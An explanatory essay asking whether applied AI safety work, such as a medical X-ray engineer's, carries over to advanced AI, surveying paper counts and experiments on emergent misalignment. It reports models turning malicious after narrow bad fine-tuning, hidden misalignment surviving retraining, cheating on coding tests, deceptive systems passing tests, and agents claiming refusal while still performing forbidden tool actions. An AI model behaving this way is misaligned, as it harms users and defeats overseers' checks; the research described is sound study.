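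Hendrycks and Mazeika offer a way to examine the claim that a particular paper will help. They wrote a questionnaire for researchers, the X-Risk Sheet, in which eight questions concern the paper's long-term effect on advanced AI:

1. How should the work reduce existential risk?
2. If it does so directly, which dangers or weaknesses does it affect?
3. If it does so indirectly, which contributing factors does it affect, such as monitoring tools or safety culture?
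4. In what future situation could it prevent a sudden, large-scale loss of life, or otherwise be highly beneficial?
5. Do the findings rest on strong assumptions, lack a demonstration on leading tasks or models, or depend heavily on training settings?
6. Is it implausible that a practical system could ever do the task much better than people?
7. Does the approach depend strongly on hand-made features, expert supervision or human reliability?
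8. Does it come at a high cost in capability or economic usefulness?

Six more questions are about whether the work improves safety more than it speeds up AI in general, and a final one is for other comments. No single answer determines whether a paper is relevant.

Suppose Marta writes a paper about an alarm for X-rays that look unlike anything in the training data. She could give a respectable answer to question 3, because Hendrycks and Mazeika use anomaly detection as their main example of research that could help people monitor advanced systems. Question 5 would be harder to answer if she had tested the alarm only on her firm's network. Question 7 would also be hard, because the alarm is useful only if a radiologist looks at the flagged image and judges it correctly. An advanced system might trigger the alarm with something no expert understood.

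Critch distrusted people who defended their work with a long chain of possible effects. Hendrycks and Mazeika are more tolerant, because they think accidents in complex systems seldom have one cause and that requiring a direct link would exclude useful work. They still expect a researcher to name the factor she hopes to improve. Marta could do this more easily for her alarm than for her choice of threshold for a collapsed lung.

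The best reply to the argument from difference is that it also applies to the dedicated safety field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that anyone who experiments on present systems to protect people from future ones must assume that the two are similar enough. A safety researcher who studies this year's best language model makes that assumption too. The gap between her system and future ones is probably smaller than Marta's, because next year's model will be more like hers than like an X-ray classifier. But this is a difference of degree, and no sharp line separates research that carries over from research that doesn't.

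Applied work can even help with one of the supposed differences. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe a test of oversight methods called sandwiching, in which the model is more capable than its supervisor but less capable than an expert. If Marta's firm adopted a general model, engineers who can't read X-rays could try to supervise its answers about them, and radiologists could judge how well the engineers did. A method that succeeded might also help when no expert exists. Her firm already has radiologists, whom a safety nonprofit would have to find and pay. The test would reveal little about deception, though, and nothing about failures that allow no second attempt.

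### Safety as a property of the setting

Another group of researchers thinks both sides pay too much attention to the model:

1. Whether an AI system causes harm depends on who uses it, for what purpose, and what protections surround it.
2. Much of this can't be learned by examining the model.
3. Therefore, nobody can establish that a system is safe by studying its model alone.
4. The surroundings differ between fields, so much safety knowledge is domain-bound.

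Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, illustrate this with phishing, in which a criminal emails someone to trick them into opening a harmful link. The email may say only that a deadline is close and that the reader should click. The harmful content is on the linked web page, which the model that wrote the email never sees. A model could avoid helping with phishing only by refusing to write ordinary emails as well, so Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences elsewhere, such as in software that scans incoming mail.

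The same point applies to Marta's software, which may be safe in one hospital but not in another. One hospital might use it as a second reader after a radiologist has examined every scan. If the software misses a collapsed lung, the radiologist has probably already seen it. Another hospital might use it at night to decide which scans can wait until morning, and a patient whose collapsed lung it misses may wait for hours.

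The idea is older than modern AI. Hendrycks and Mazeika draw on Nancy Leveson, a specialist in systems safety, who treats safety as an emergent property, meaning that it arises from how machines, people and rules interact. Searching for a single root cause can miss these interactions. If Marta makes her software more sensitive, it finds more disease but also raises more false alarms. Radiologists may then start to ignore the alarms, and the hospital could miss more disease than before.

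*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children and AI, also treats harm as a joint product of the model, its users and its setting. It records which harms and failures occurred together but doesn't claim that one caused the other. It can therefore support the broad view, but it can't show how much of the harm came from the setting.

Step 4 is also too hasty, because people may be able to study and manage different settings in similar ways. ISO 26262, for example, adapts IEC 61508, a general international standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, to road vehicles. Hendrycks and Mazeika list design principles that many industries share, such as keeping several layers of defence and giving each part of a system only the permissions it needs. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which looks for lessons for AI in earlier technological disasters,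 recommends senior safety staff, rewards for persistent critics and honest reviews after near misses. A hospital or a frontier lab could adopt any of these practices. So systems safety suggests that much of the knowledge of how to find out whether a system is safe can carry over to other fields, even though the finding itself does not.

Narayanan and Kapoor also limit their claim, which is mainly about misuse. They think their argument is weaker for accidents and reward hacking. They say that studying the model makes sense when people rely too much on its flawed medical advice. They also think some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so developers should train models to refuse those requests.

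In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket rules against either are unhelpful. Marta could retrain her network on bedside images, or she could stop the hospital from sending it any. The better choice depends on the cost and on how reliably the staff would follow a rule against sending them.

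A stronger reply is that an advanced system may not stay within the setting it was built for. Korzekwa (2023) argued in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* that many proposals for regulating advanced AI don't account for the technical and strategic realities of making it safely. An X-ray reader does one job in one place, but a general agent that can write and run code may act in places its owner never considered. A model inclined to deceive people could be dangerous in almost any of them, so it becomes much more important to know what the model itself tends to do.

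In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the systems can do. They consider societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. If they are right, Marta could help protect people from advanced AI with knowledge that doesn't carry over to other fields, for instance by helping hospitals keep reading scans after an AI-assisted attack has shut down their networks.

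Resilience helps only if people can still respond. Hendrycks and Mazeika informally estimate risk by multiplying a danger's severity by people's exposure and vulnerability, then dividing by their ability to cope. They note that this ability may be zero if people lose control of a powerful AI system. Better hospital backups would help in many AI disasters, but not in a loss of control like this.

### One field or two?

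The remaining argument concerns the boundaries of the field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini oppose a separate discipline for catastrophic risks from future AI, for these reasons:

1. Most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models, whatever harm the researcher has in mind.
2. Ordinary and catastrophic harms often have the same causes.
3. A field restricted to catastrophic harm neglects people and projects that could make AI safer.
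4. Therefore, AI safety should be one field, which includes all research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI systems.

They call this the Safety Conception and compare it with two narrower ones. The Catastrophic Conception restricts the field, entirely or mainly, to catastrophic risks from future systems. The Engineering Conception includes only work that uses the methods of safety engineering, which would exclude, for example, philosophical work on whether intelligent agents have reasons to seek power.

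Harding and Kirk-Giannini's best example of a shared cause is that a language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training text. A researcher who learned how to remove one kind of material might well learn something about the other. They also imagine two papers that report similar experiments, only one of which mentions future systems. Under the Catastrophic Conception, the paper that mentions them counts as safety research and the other doesn't, although its experiments are no better. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want researchers on both kinds of harm to attend the same conferences, labs to stop separating "ethics" teams from "safety" teams, and funders to consider work that never mentions existential risk.

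They discuss the worry that catastrophic risks would then receive less attention. They answer that work on those risks would lose only its *automatic* priority and would still come first if it did the most to reduce harm, though they suspect it would not. Their answer assumes that a research community can compare projects on their merits, which is hard when one project prevents injuries that people can count and the other might prevent a disaster that has never happened. Funders may reasonably reserve money for the second kind because they expect to undervalue it otherwise.

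*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) gives reasons to keep some boundaries between fields. In safety science, a common definition of safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. AI researchers have since stretched the word to include systemic injustice, existential risk and milder harms to mental wellbeing. On this account, neither social harms nor extinction was a central concern of safety science. Marta's ordinary work, preventing injuries to patients, fits that field's definition better than work on either of those does.

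Fearnley and Habli don't say whether the wider meaning of "safety" is better overall. It may lead developers to consider more kinds of harm and to state which ones they have dealt with. But if everything is a safety issue, the word gives little practical guidance. Separate fields can make it clearer who is responsible for a problem and which methods suit it. A loose definition also makes it easier for a company to present general capability gains as progress on safety.

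The more serious problem for Marta's decision is that knowledge doesn't necessarily carry over within a field. Dermatologists and heart surgeons both practise medicine, but most of what they know about their own patients' diseases is of little use to each other. Under the Safety Conception, Marta could call herself an AI safety researcher tomorrow without changing anything she does. That might help her get funding or meet people, but it would not make her X-ray findings true of advanced AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves say that traditional safety engineering has no analogue for the harms of autonomous AI agents, so their case for one field allows for quite large differences within it.

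### Sorting what the engineer knows

The four arguments about whether Marta's knowledge carries over are partly about different things she knows, so they disagree less than they seem to. She knows *methods*, such as testing on unseen images and tracing an error back to faulty training data. She also knows *causes of failure*, such as the software copying mistakes in old reports; *hazards*, such as how quickly a collapsed lung can become dangerous; and *institutions*, including how hospitals report errors and when radiologists stop paying attention to alarms.

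| What Marta knows | If failures are shared | If advanced AI is different | If safety depends on the setting | If AI safety is one field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Most carry over | Those that need honest tests or competent judges may not | Ways of studying a whole system carry over best | Many carry over |
| Causes of failure | General causes carry over | Some do, but new causes may appear | Causes in the model may; causes in the hospital mostly don't | Shared causes carry over |
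| Hazards | Mostly stay in medicine | Mostly stay in medicine | Stay in medicine, where they are essential | Count as safety knowledge, but mostly stay in medicine |
| Institutions | The argument is largely silent | Some lessons help, but not enough alone | Good practices carry over; local rules don't | Useful to the wider field |

The sharpest disagreement is about whether methods carry over. Marta's test on unseen images is reliable only if the software behaves the same way in use, so a deceptive system could pass it. Her way of finding faulty labels is less open to this objection because she examines the data instead of trusting the model's behaviour. But someone still has to recognise a wrong label, which may be difficult when the task is beyond human experts.

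Whether a cause of failure is relevant outside her field depends largely on how generally she describes it. "Bedside machines make hearts look larger" is useful to a hospital but irrelevant to a chatbot. "A system may fail on data unlike its training data" is true of both, but safety researchers already know it. To contribute something by staying in her field, she would need a finding more general than the first and more specific than the second, such as an explanation of which irrelevant features a network tends to rely on and how to predict this before anyone uses it. The argument from shared failures is a reason to look for such a finding, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists.

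Marta's knowledge of institutions may be easier to undervalue because it looks specific to hospitals. The rules for approving medical software won't help her at a frontier lab. But a lab that monitors thousands of AI agents also needs people to read its alarms, and like hospital staff, they may stop reading them if nearly all are false. Marta has seen how that happens and perhaps tried to prevent it. She could bring this experience to a safety team even if the team had no use for her network.

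## What counts of published papers show about who does safety research

Who has published safety research is also relevant to Marta's question. If hospitals, carmakers and banks had produced many of the papers that safety researchers use, she would have some reason to think she could contribute from her firm. Several groups have counted safety papers, and their totals range from a few hundred to tens of thousands, largely because they define "safety" differently.

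### A review of 383 papers

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) wrote *AI Safety for Everyone* in response to the view that AI safety is mainly about existential risk. On 1 November 2023 they searched Web of Science and Scopus, two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research. They looked for papers that contained a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term for some stage in a system's life, such as "design" or "deploy". They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers.

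They kept 383 of these, or about 14%. They dropped papers that were not mainly about AI and papers that did not give the need for safe AI as a motive. They also dropped any paper whose contribution was specific to one application domain and offered nothing to AI safety in general.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the remaining papers into eight kinds of risk:

| Kind of risk, most frequent first | What the papers study |
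|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | Wrong labels, corrupted inputs and unusual cases that make a model less accurate |
| Lack of monitoring | Models whose workings people cannot inspect, and ways of explaining them |
| System misspecification | Wrong requirements or design choices, and models that developers cannot update quickly enough |
| Lack of control enforcement | Systems whose goals differ from what people prefer |
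| Unsafe exploration | Systems that learn by trying dangerous actions |
| Adversarial attacks | Inputs or training data that someone has altered to cause errors |
| Non-stationary distributions | Data that change over time, a form of distribution shift |
| Undesirable behaviour | Agents that tamper with their own rewards or resist correction, and existential risk |

Marta deals with the most common kind whenever she finds a mislabelled scan. The few papers that discuss existential risk directly belong to the least common kind.

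Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also mapped which terms appear together in titles and abstracts, and found four clusters. The largest contains terms about people, health and society, along with trust, accountability and safety assurance. The others cover reinforcement learning under safety constraints, supervised learning (in which a model learns from labelled examples, as Marta's does), and adversarial attacks and defences. They compared these clusters with older kinds of engineering. Aviation safety also protects the public, control theory also keeps machines within limits, and reliability engineers also want a product to work in varied conditions. They concluded that AI safety research is a natural extension of this older practice.

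The resemblance is real, but it is partly a result of the search terms. Statisticians have long called a method "robust" if a few odd data points don't change its results much, so a search for "robust" and "machine learning" will find many papers about outliers. The rule about motives should have removed papers that weren't motivated by AI safety, but one paper the review cites under noise and outliers comes from a journal of industrial process control. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that the search also missed most preprints and all of the online forums where people discuss advanced AI.

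Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh later added some of the missing work in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026). They collected papers from 35 safety labs and individual researchers and applied the same exclusion rules. The collection grew to 1,780 papers, more than three quarters of them new. They now described safety research as mainly anticipatory and focused on risks from what AI systems can do. Part of the change may come from their new purpose of comparing safety with AI ethics, but it also suggests that their earlier description depended heavily on where they had looked.

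### Kasirzadeh's case for a broader mandate

In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh (2025) used the review of 383 papers to argue that AI policy should borrow from safety work in aviation, nuclear power, medicines and computer security. She noted that the literature had grown steadily since 2016, that only a very small fraction of it dealt explicitly with extinction, and that about two thirds of the papers proposed or tested a practical remedy. She thinks this resembles the early history of safety in those fields, where people learned to build in backups, watch for deviations and revise the rules as evidence accumulated.

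She expects this to let legislators write rules about failures that people can observe, without first agreeing on how likely superintelligence is. She also expects it to give companies measurable standards and make engineers who don't share the worry about extinction more willing to help. She proposes compulsory robustness tests for AI in safety-critical settings, a confidential database of near misses like the one in aviation, expert bodies that audit models and check developers' claims, and public money for open-source monitoring tools. Marta already investigates her software's mistakes, so she could contribute to the database immediately.

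One objection is that remedies for present systems won't work on superintelligent ones. Kasirzadeh replies that safety engineering has always been incremental, and that early aircraft inspections developed into today's strict standards over decades of learning from failures. This reply doesn't cover failures that allow no second attempt. Another objection is that talk of extinction attracts attention and money to important problems. She answers, more persuasively, that such talk can also crowd out other research and damage public trust, and that visible benefits now could help sustain spending on long-term risks.

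However, the number of papers on a risk is poor evidence of how large that risk is. Researchers publish on problems for which they have data and methods, and nobody has data on extinction by AI. The review supports Kasirzadeh's claim that much published safety work is practical engineering. It can't show that this engineering will be enough for advanced AI, and she doesn't claim it does.

### Safety papers at three conferences

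A larger count, from 2026, covers every paper accepted since 2019 at three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model sorted 55,794 papers into four classes, based on their titles and abstracts: the safety of frontier models; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. It classed 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as safety. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 1.5% in 2023 and 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place. The largest safety topics over the whole period were interpretability, with 657 papers, and alignment training, with 457.

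In the same count, 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019 (56%) named at least one organisation, training programme or funder from a list of safety groups, either on the first page or in the acknowledgements. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers with full text available (16%) did. The number of papers naming a listed group grew thirtyfold, while the number of other safety papers grew from 4 to 804.

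The early percentage is unreliable because reclassifying a single paper would change it by 11 points. The search probably missed about a tenth of the connections, and correcting for that would raise the recent percentage to between 17% and 18%. Either way, most recent safety papers at these conferences came from people with no visible connection to the listed organisations.

This is mildly encouraging for Marta on access, since it is some evidence that people can get safety research into a leading conference without a job at a safety institute or a grant from a safety funder. But being outside the list doesn't mean working in an applied domain. An engineer at a carmaker is outside it, but so is a professor who studies only deception in language models on an ordinary government grant. Google DeepMind is on the list, so a safety paper by someone there who works on medical AI would count as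 connected. The fall from 56% to 16% could have happened without any more papers from hospitals, banks or firms like Marta's.

### Where Marta's paper would go

Suppose Marta publishes her paper on the alarm for unfamiliar X-rays. Whether it counts as safety research depends on who is counting.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh would keep a medical paper only if they thought it had something to offer outside medicine. Their rule is sensible for a review of general methods, but it means that nobody can use the 383 papers to show that safety knowledge carries over between fields, because they had already removed the papers from which they judged it didn't. They don't report how many papers the rule removed.

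In the conference count, the alarm would most likely fall under reliability, which is not counted as safety. Silva and Oduro (2026) used similar classes in *Whose Safety?*, a study of how far safety research deals with harm to Black communities, and published their rules for borderline cases. They chose a narrow definition of safety because it matches the one in AI companies' own risk policies. Under their rules, a paper on altered images that fool a narrow vision model is about reliability, while a paper on inputs that fool a language model is about safety. If Marta's firm replaced its network with a general model, her next paper on the same weakness could be classed as safety instead of reliability.

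Silva and Oduro also measured how much the definition of safety matters. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, had used a broader definition that includes robustness and explainability. Silva and Oduro classified 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety, and put only 27% under safety, 31% under reliability, 32% under general machine learning and the rest under ethics.

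The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University uses a still broader definition. It counts research on making AI systems do their intended job, with few side effects, in real-world conditions. Marta's alarm easily fits this definition. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that about 45,000 safety-related articles appeared between 2018 and 2023. That is more than a hundred times as many as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh kept, but only about 2% of AI research.

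### Reading only the title and abstract

The conference count and Silva and Oduro's study both rely on a language model that was given only titles and abstracts. If Marta called her paper "Detecting unfamiliar chest X-rays" and explained the general method only on page six, the model would probably connect it only with X-rays. An author can also mention advanced AI in the abstract of a paper that has little to do with it.

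Silva and Oduro checked their labels by having another company's model classify a sample. After the sample was weighted to represent all 69,290 papers in their study, the two models agreed on 98% of decisions about whether to keep a paper as ethics or safety. They agreed on 85% of decisions about whether that concern was a main goal of the paper or a side note, but most papers were labeled as having it as a main goal, so the models would often have agreed by chance. Their Cohen's kappa on this question was 0.46, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. One of the researchers then judged the cases where the models disagreed and sided with the original label in 96 of 131, but nobody checked for papers that both models had got wrong.

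Silva and Oduro found that safety's share of papers at ten conferences rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. In the three-conference count, it rose from 0.7% to 6.1% over the same years. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because both counts used DeepSeek models to sort many of the same papers into nearly the same four classes. The rise is probably real, but the size of the field, and whether Marta belongs to it, still depend on how safety research is defined.

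### Counts that record the authors' employer or field

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to what Marta needs, because it records both where authors worked and which applications they wrote about. Strauss, Moure and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025, from five AI companies and six American universities, and classed 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. They also searched titles and abstracts for words that suggest a field, such as "hospital" and "clinician" for medicine.

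Strauss and colleagues found few papers on the applications and risks they considered most serious, which included medicine, finance, misinformation and false statements by models. These made up 6% of the universities' generative AI papers and 4% of the companies'. Crediting each institution according to its share of a paper's authors, they counted 53 university papers and 9 company papers on medicine. About a quarter of these, or roughly 16 papers in five years, were on safety or reliability.

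Even this count leaves out most applied work. The only companies it includes are Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so its "corporate" authors all work at large AI developers, not at firms like Marta's. The paper search also required terms such as "language model" or "transformer", which many papers on X-ray networks would not contain.

A few applied companies appear in ETO's figures. Robert Bosch, which makes car parts and industrial equipment, had at least one author on 93 safety articles between 2019 and 2024, compared with 83 for the chipmaker Nvidia. So engineers in an applied domain can publish safety research in ETO's broad sense. The figure doesn't show how many of the 93 articles contain anything useful to people who work on advanced AI.

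Recording authors' employers is also difficult. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) tried to sort 33,061 AI preprints from 2024 into academic, industrial and mixed, and could not place 9,720 of them, or 29%. People who publish on safety only once are especially easy to miss. When Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship, they had to drop everyone with only one paper in their collection. This removed 78% of the authors, and would have removed an X-ray engineer with a single safety paper. Among the authors who remained, 83% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics.

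A very large body of applied work might contain useful findings. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine published between 2019 and 2024, about a tenth of all AI research in English, and another 23,000 on self-driving vehicles and other autonomous systems. If one in a hundred of the medical articles contained a safety lesson that held outside medicine, about 2,000 articles would qualify, almost as many as all the safety papers in the three-conference count. If the share were one in ten thousand, only 20 would. None of the counts shows which share is more realistic.

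To find out, someone would have to start with the medical and driving papers, whatever their authors called them, and trace which ones safety researchers later used. The researchers who did the three-conference count have suggested a smaller version, checking whether papers from the listed safety organisations cite outside work.

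## Experiments on whether safety carries from one domain to another

Experiments on models come closer than counts of papers to showing whether a safety lesson from one field holds in another. In a typical experiment, researchers train a model on material from a single field, such as medical advice, and test how it behaves outside that field.

These experiments measure whether a model's behaviour carries over from one domain to another, so they bear only indirectly on Marta's question of whether her own knowledge would. None of the researchers compared how far engineers from hospitals and engineers from AI labs got on the same safety problem. But suppose a model that learns to give bad medical advice also starts to give bad financial advice, and one change inside the model causes both. Someone who studied that change using only medical data would also have learned something about financial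 advice. If the two faults had separate causes, the findings would apply only to medicine.

### A model that learned to write insecure code

*Emergent misalignment* is harmful behaviour that appears across many subjects after a model is fine-tuned on bad examples from one. Betley and colleagues discovered it by accident and reported it in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. When a user asked for one thing it wanted, for example, it answered that it wished it could kill humans who are dangerous to it.

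*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) describes the controls. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user explained that it was for a legitimate purpose, such as testing a security scanner.

So the code alone can't explain the change. A flawed program is helpful when someone has asked for it, but harmful when a programmer slips it into a customer's project without saying so. The model may have learned from what the answers implied about the kind of person who would write them.

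### Bad advice in eight ordinary fields

To find out whether code was a special case, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) ran similar experiments at OpenAI with advice on health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each field, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions and three sets of answers. One set was correct, one was obviously wrong (telling people never to see a doctor, for example), and one was wrong in subtler, more technical ways. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set, then asked each copy 44 questions on many subjects. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical.

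Training on wrong answers in any of the eight fields led to broad misalignment, while training on correct answers did not. After training on bad car-maintenance advice, GPT-4o responded to a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. The effect was similar in size across the eight fields and smaller for insecure code. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. This is a problem for a firm that fine-tunes a model on its own records, because subtle errors are the ones its reviewers are most likely to miss.

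Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers. The training included no bad examples and only gave the model a higher score when its answers were wrong. The model became misaligned too, and in its written reasoning it sometimes took on another character, such as a "bad boy persona".

To look for a cause, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that broke down the model's internal activity into 2.1 million simpler features. They looked for features that became more active after the bad training, then strengthened or weakened them. The most influential feature, which they called the "toxic persona", responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better.

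Their explanation is that a general model learns to imitate many characters from the text it first trains on. Malicious or sarcastic characters are more likely than helpful ones to give bad advice about brakes, so training on such advice makes the model more likely to imitate those characters, including when it talks about money.

The toxic persona may also be useful as an early warning of misalignment. It became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment itself appeared once 25% of the health advice examples were subtly wrong, or 75% of the code examples.

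Wang and colleagues took the model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it further on secure code. Only 120 to 200 examples were needed to nearly eliminate the misalignment. Correct health advice reduced general misalignment nearly as well, leaving a rate of 0.5% after the same amount of training. But the model repaired with health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code.

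All of these wrong answers came from GPT-4o, and real mistakes may have a weaker effect. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar persona features in four open-weight models and traced them to documents by human writers. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on the same content did after a model rewrote it as questions and answers. A hospital that trained a model on old records full of ordinary human errors might therefore not make it misaligned.

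### Different training sets, different faults

Most studies of emergent misalignment report one number, the share of a model's answers that another model judges to be misaligned. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026), Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues present a benchmark that measures eight kinds of behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination, flattery and dangerous advice. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 training sets and tested them on questions from outside each set's subject, so a model trained on bad medical advice would not count as emergently misaligned just for giving more of it.

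For each behaviour, let *r* be how often the model showed it before fine-tuning and *r*′ how often afterwards. The score is

Δ = (*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*),

which is the increase as a share of the largest possible increase. If a model deceived people in 60% of cases before and 80% afterwards, Δ would be 0.5.

The average over all behaviours and training sets ranged from 0.001 for the model Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Ministral also became worse at ordinary tasks, so part of its score may reflect incompetence. Qwen3.8 may be no safer than the other models, only harder to alter with this fine-tuning method, which changed only some parts of its unusual architecture.

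Different training sets also led to different faults. Models trained on insecure code averaged zero on the eight questions that many earlier studies relied on, but their discrimination score on the new benchmark rose by 0.18. Models trained on wrong mathematics answers also scored zero on the old questions, but their deception score rose by 0.31. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the old questions. In 68% of the pairs, scores for at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20.

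This limits what one field can learn from another. If a hospital finds that fine-tuning has made its model deceptive, it has good reason to warn a bank that fine-tuning can do unexpected damage, but it can't tell the bank which kind of damage to look for, particularly if the bank started from a different model. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once and used two language models as judges, so the exact scores could change if someone repeated the work.

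### Rival explanations

Researchers still disagree about why the effect spreads, but the persona explanation has gained support since 2025. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on four unrelated subjects drew on the same small set of internal features, which the model had before fine-tuning. Blocking those features during fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had received no bad training raised broad misalignment to as much as 45.4%.

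Giordani thinks training on insecure code may only erode a model's earlier training in good behaviour, exposing harmful tendencies it already had rather than giving it a new malicious character. He compared three versions of one Qwen model: the original, a version trained to be a well-behaved assistant, and that assistant after further training on insecure code. The original and the insecure-code version both assigned a fairly high probability to a harmful sentence, while the assistant assigned it a very low one.

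One of OpenAI's experiments counts against this. Wang and colleagues repeated their work on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. It already gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, in a few narrow areas, and became broadly misaligned after training on bad advice. Loss of safety training can't explain that change, but the model had learned to be helpful, and perhaps it lost some of that.

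*Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes another proposal, that general malice is more stable for a model to learn than a narrow rule such as "give bad advice, but only about cars", and also fits the training data better. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, emphasise that misalignment spreads unevenly. They could partly predict which questions a model would answer badly after fine-tuning from its internal activity beforehand. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) investigates the related idea that the spread depends on how similar a question and the training examples look to the model. If so, training on bad medical advice would affect a model's answers on some subjects much more than on others.

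Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, suspect that superficial features of the data explain much of what earlier researchers saw. They trained one open-weight model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and it then resisted the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the rapid realignment largely disappeared and the second round could misalign the model again. They used a different model from OpenAI's, so this doesn't overturn OpenAI's earlier finding, but it is a good reason to repeat that experiment with answers of equal length.

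Retraining a model may also hide its misalignment without removing it. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites experiments in which models later trained on harmless data showed no misalignment on general tests but still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the original bad examples. If the original bad examples were medical, a hospital could test its model with questions about politics and money, find no problem, and still get misaligned answers about medication.

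According to Domingues and colleagues, each explanation is based on a different combination of data, models and training methods, so nobody can yet test them against one another. But in most of them, the cause is in the model and its training, and the explanation would apply equally to medical, legal and financial data. That is encouraging for someone who hopes to do general research with data from one field.

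### Good behaviour can spread too

A year after the experiments on bad advice, OpenAI tried the reverse and trained a model to behave well. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, listed 15 traits they wanted the model to have, such as honesty, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. They had a language model invent difficult conversations to test these traits, and rewarded the model they were training for responding well.

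In the version most relevant to Marta, all of these conversations were about health. They made up 5% of the training, and the other 95% was the same as for a comparison model that received only standard training. On 19 tests unrelated to health, the health-trained model did better by an average of 11.3 percentage points. It improved on 17 of the tests, 14 of them by a statistically significant amount, and did significantly worse on one. The largest gain described was on programming tasks that had no honest solution, where the score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

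They also trained a model without any conversations about health and science. It still improved on tests of health and mental-health advice, so the benefit carried over in both directions.

Other researchers found something similar on a smaller scale. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) reports that a model became safer in categories of harm deliberately excluded from its training examples.

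In the health experiment, Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI first chose the traits, mostly from earlier alignment research, and then used medicine as the setting in which to reward them. A model can practise caution with a patient who asks about stopping a drug or with an engineer about to install risky new software. The result therefore doesn't show that a model becomes honest by training on ordinary medical data or learning to pass medical exams.

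### Refusing in words and acting anyway

General-purpose models increasingly work as agents that use software tools to search records, send files or change settings, but most safety tests examine only what a model writes. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested whether a model that refuses a harmful request in its text also refrains from carrying it out with its tools.

In February 2026 they gave six leading models simulated tools and fictional private records in six fields. The requests asked for data that the model should not touch, in most cases with some trick to get around its safety training. A response counted as safe in action only if the model never attempted a forbidden use of a tool. With ordinary instructions, the results were as follows:

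| Field | Average share of safe actions | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 20% | 2% and 67% |
| Computer infrastructure | 21% | 5% and 49% |
| Pharmaceuticals | 33% | 15% and 90% |
| Finance | 33% | 9% and 80% |
| Law | 54% | 41% and 94% |
| Human resources | 56% | 33% and 98% |

All six models sometimes said they were refusing a request while carrying it out. For example, a model might explain that it had to protect patients' data but look up the patients anyway. This happened 219 times even when the models had instructions to check that each action was authorised. Nearly half of those cases were in law, where words such as "privilege" and "confidentiality" reliably prompted a refusal but didn't always stop the action. A lawyer reading only the replies would therefore have overestimated the models' safety.

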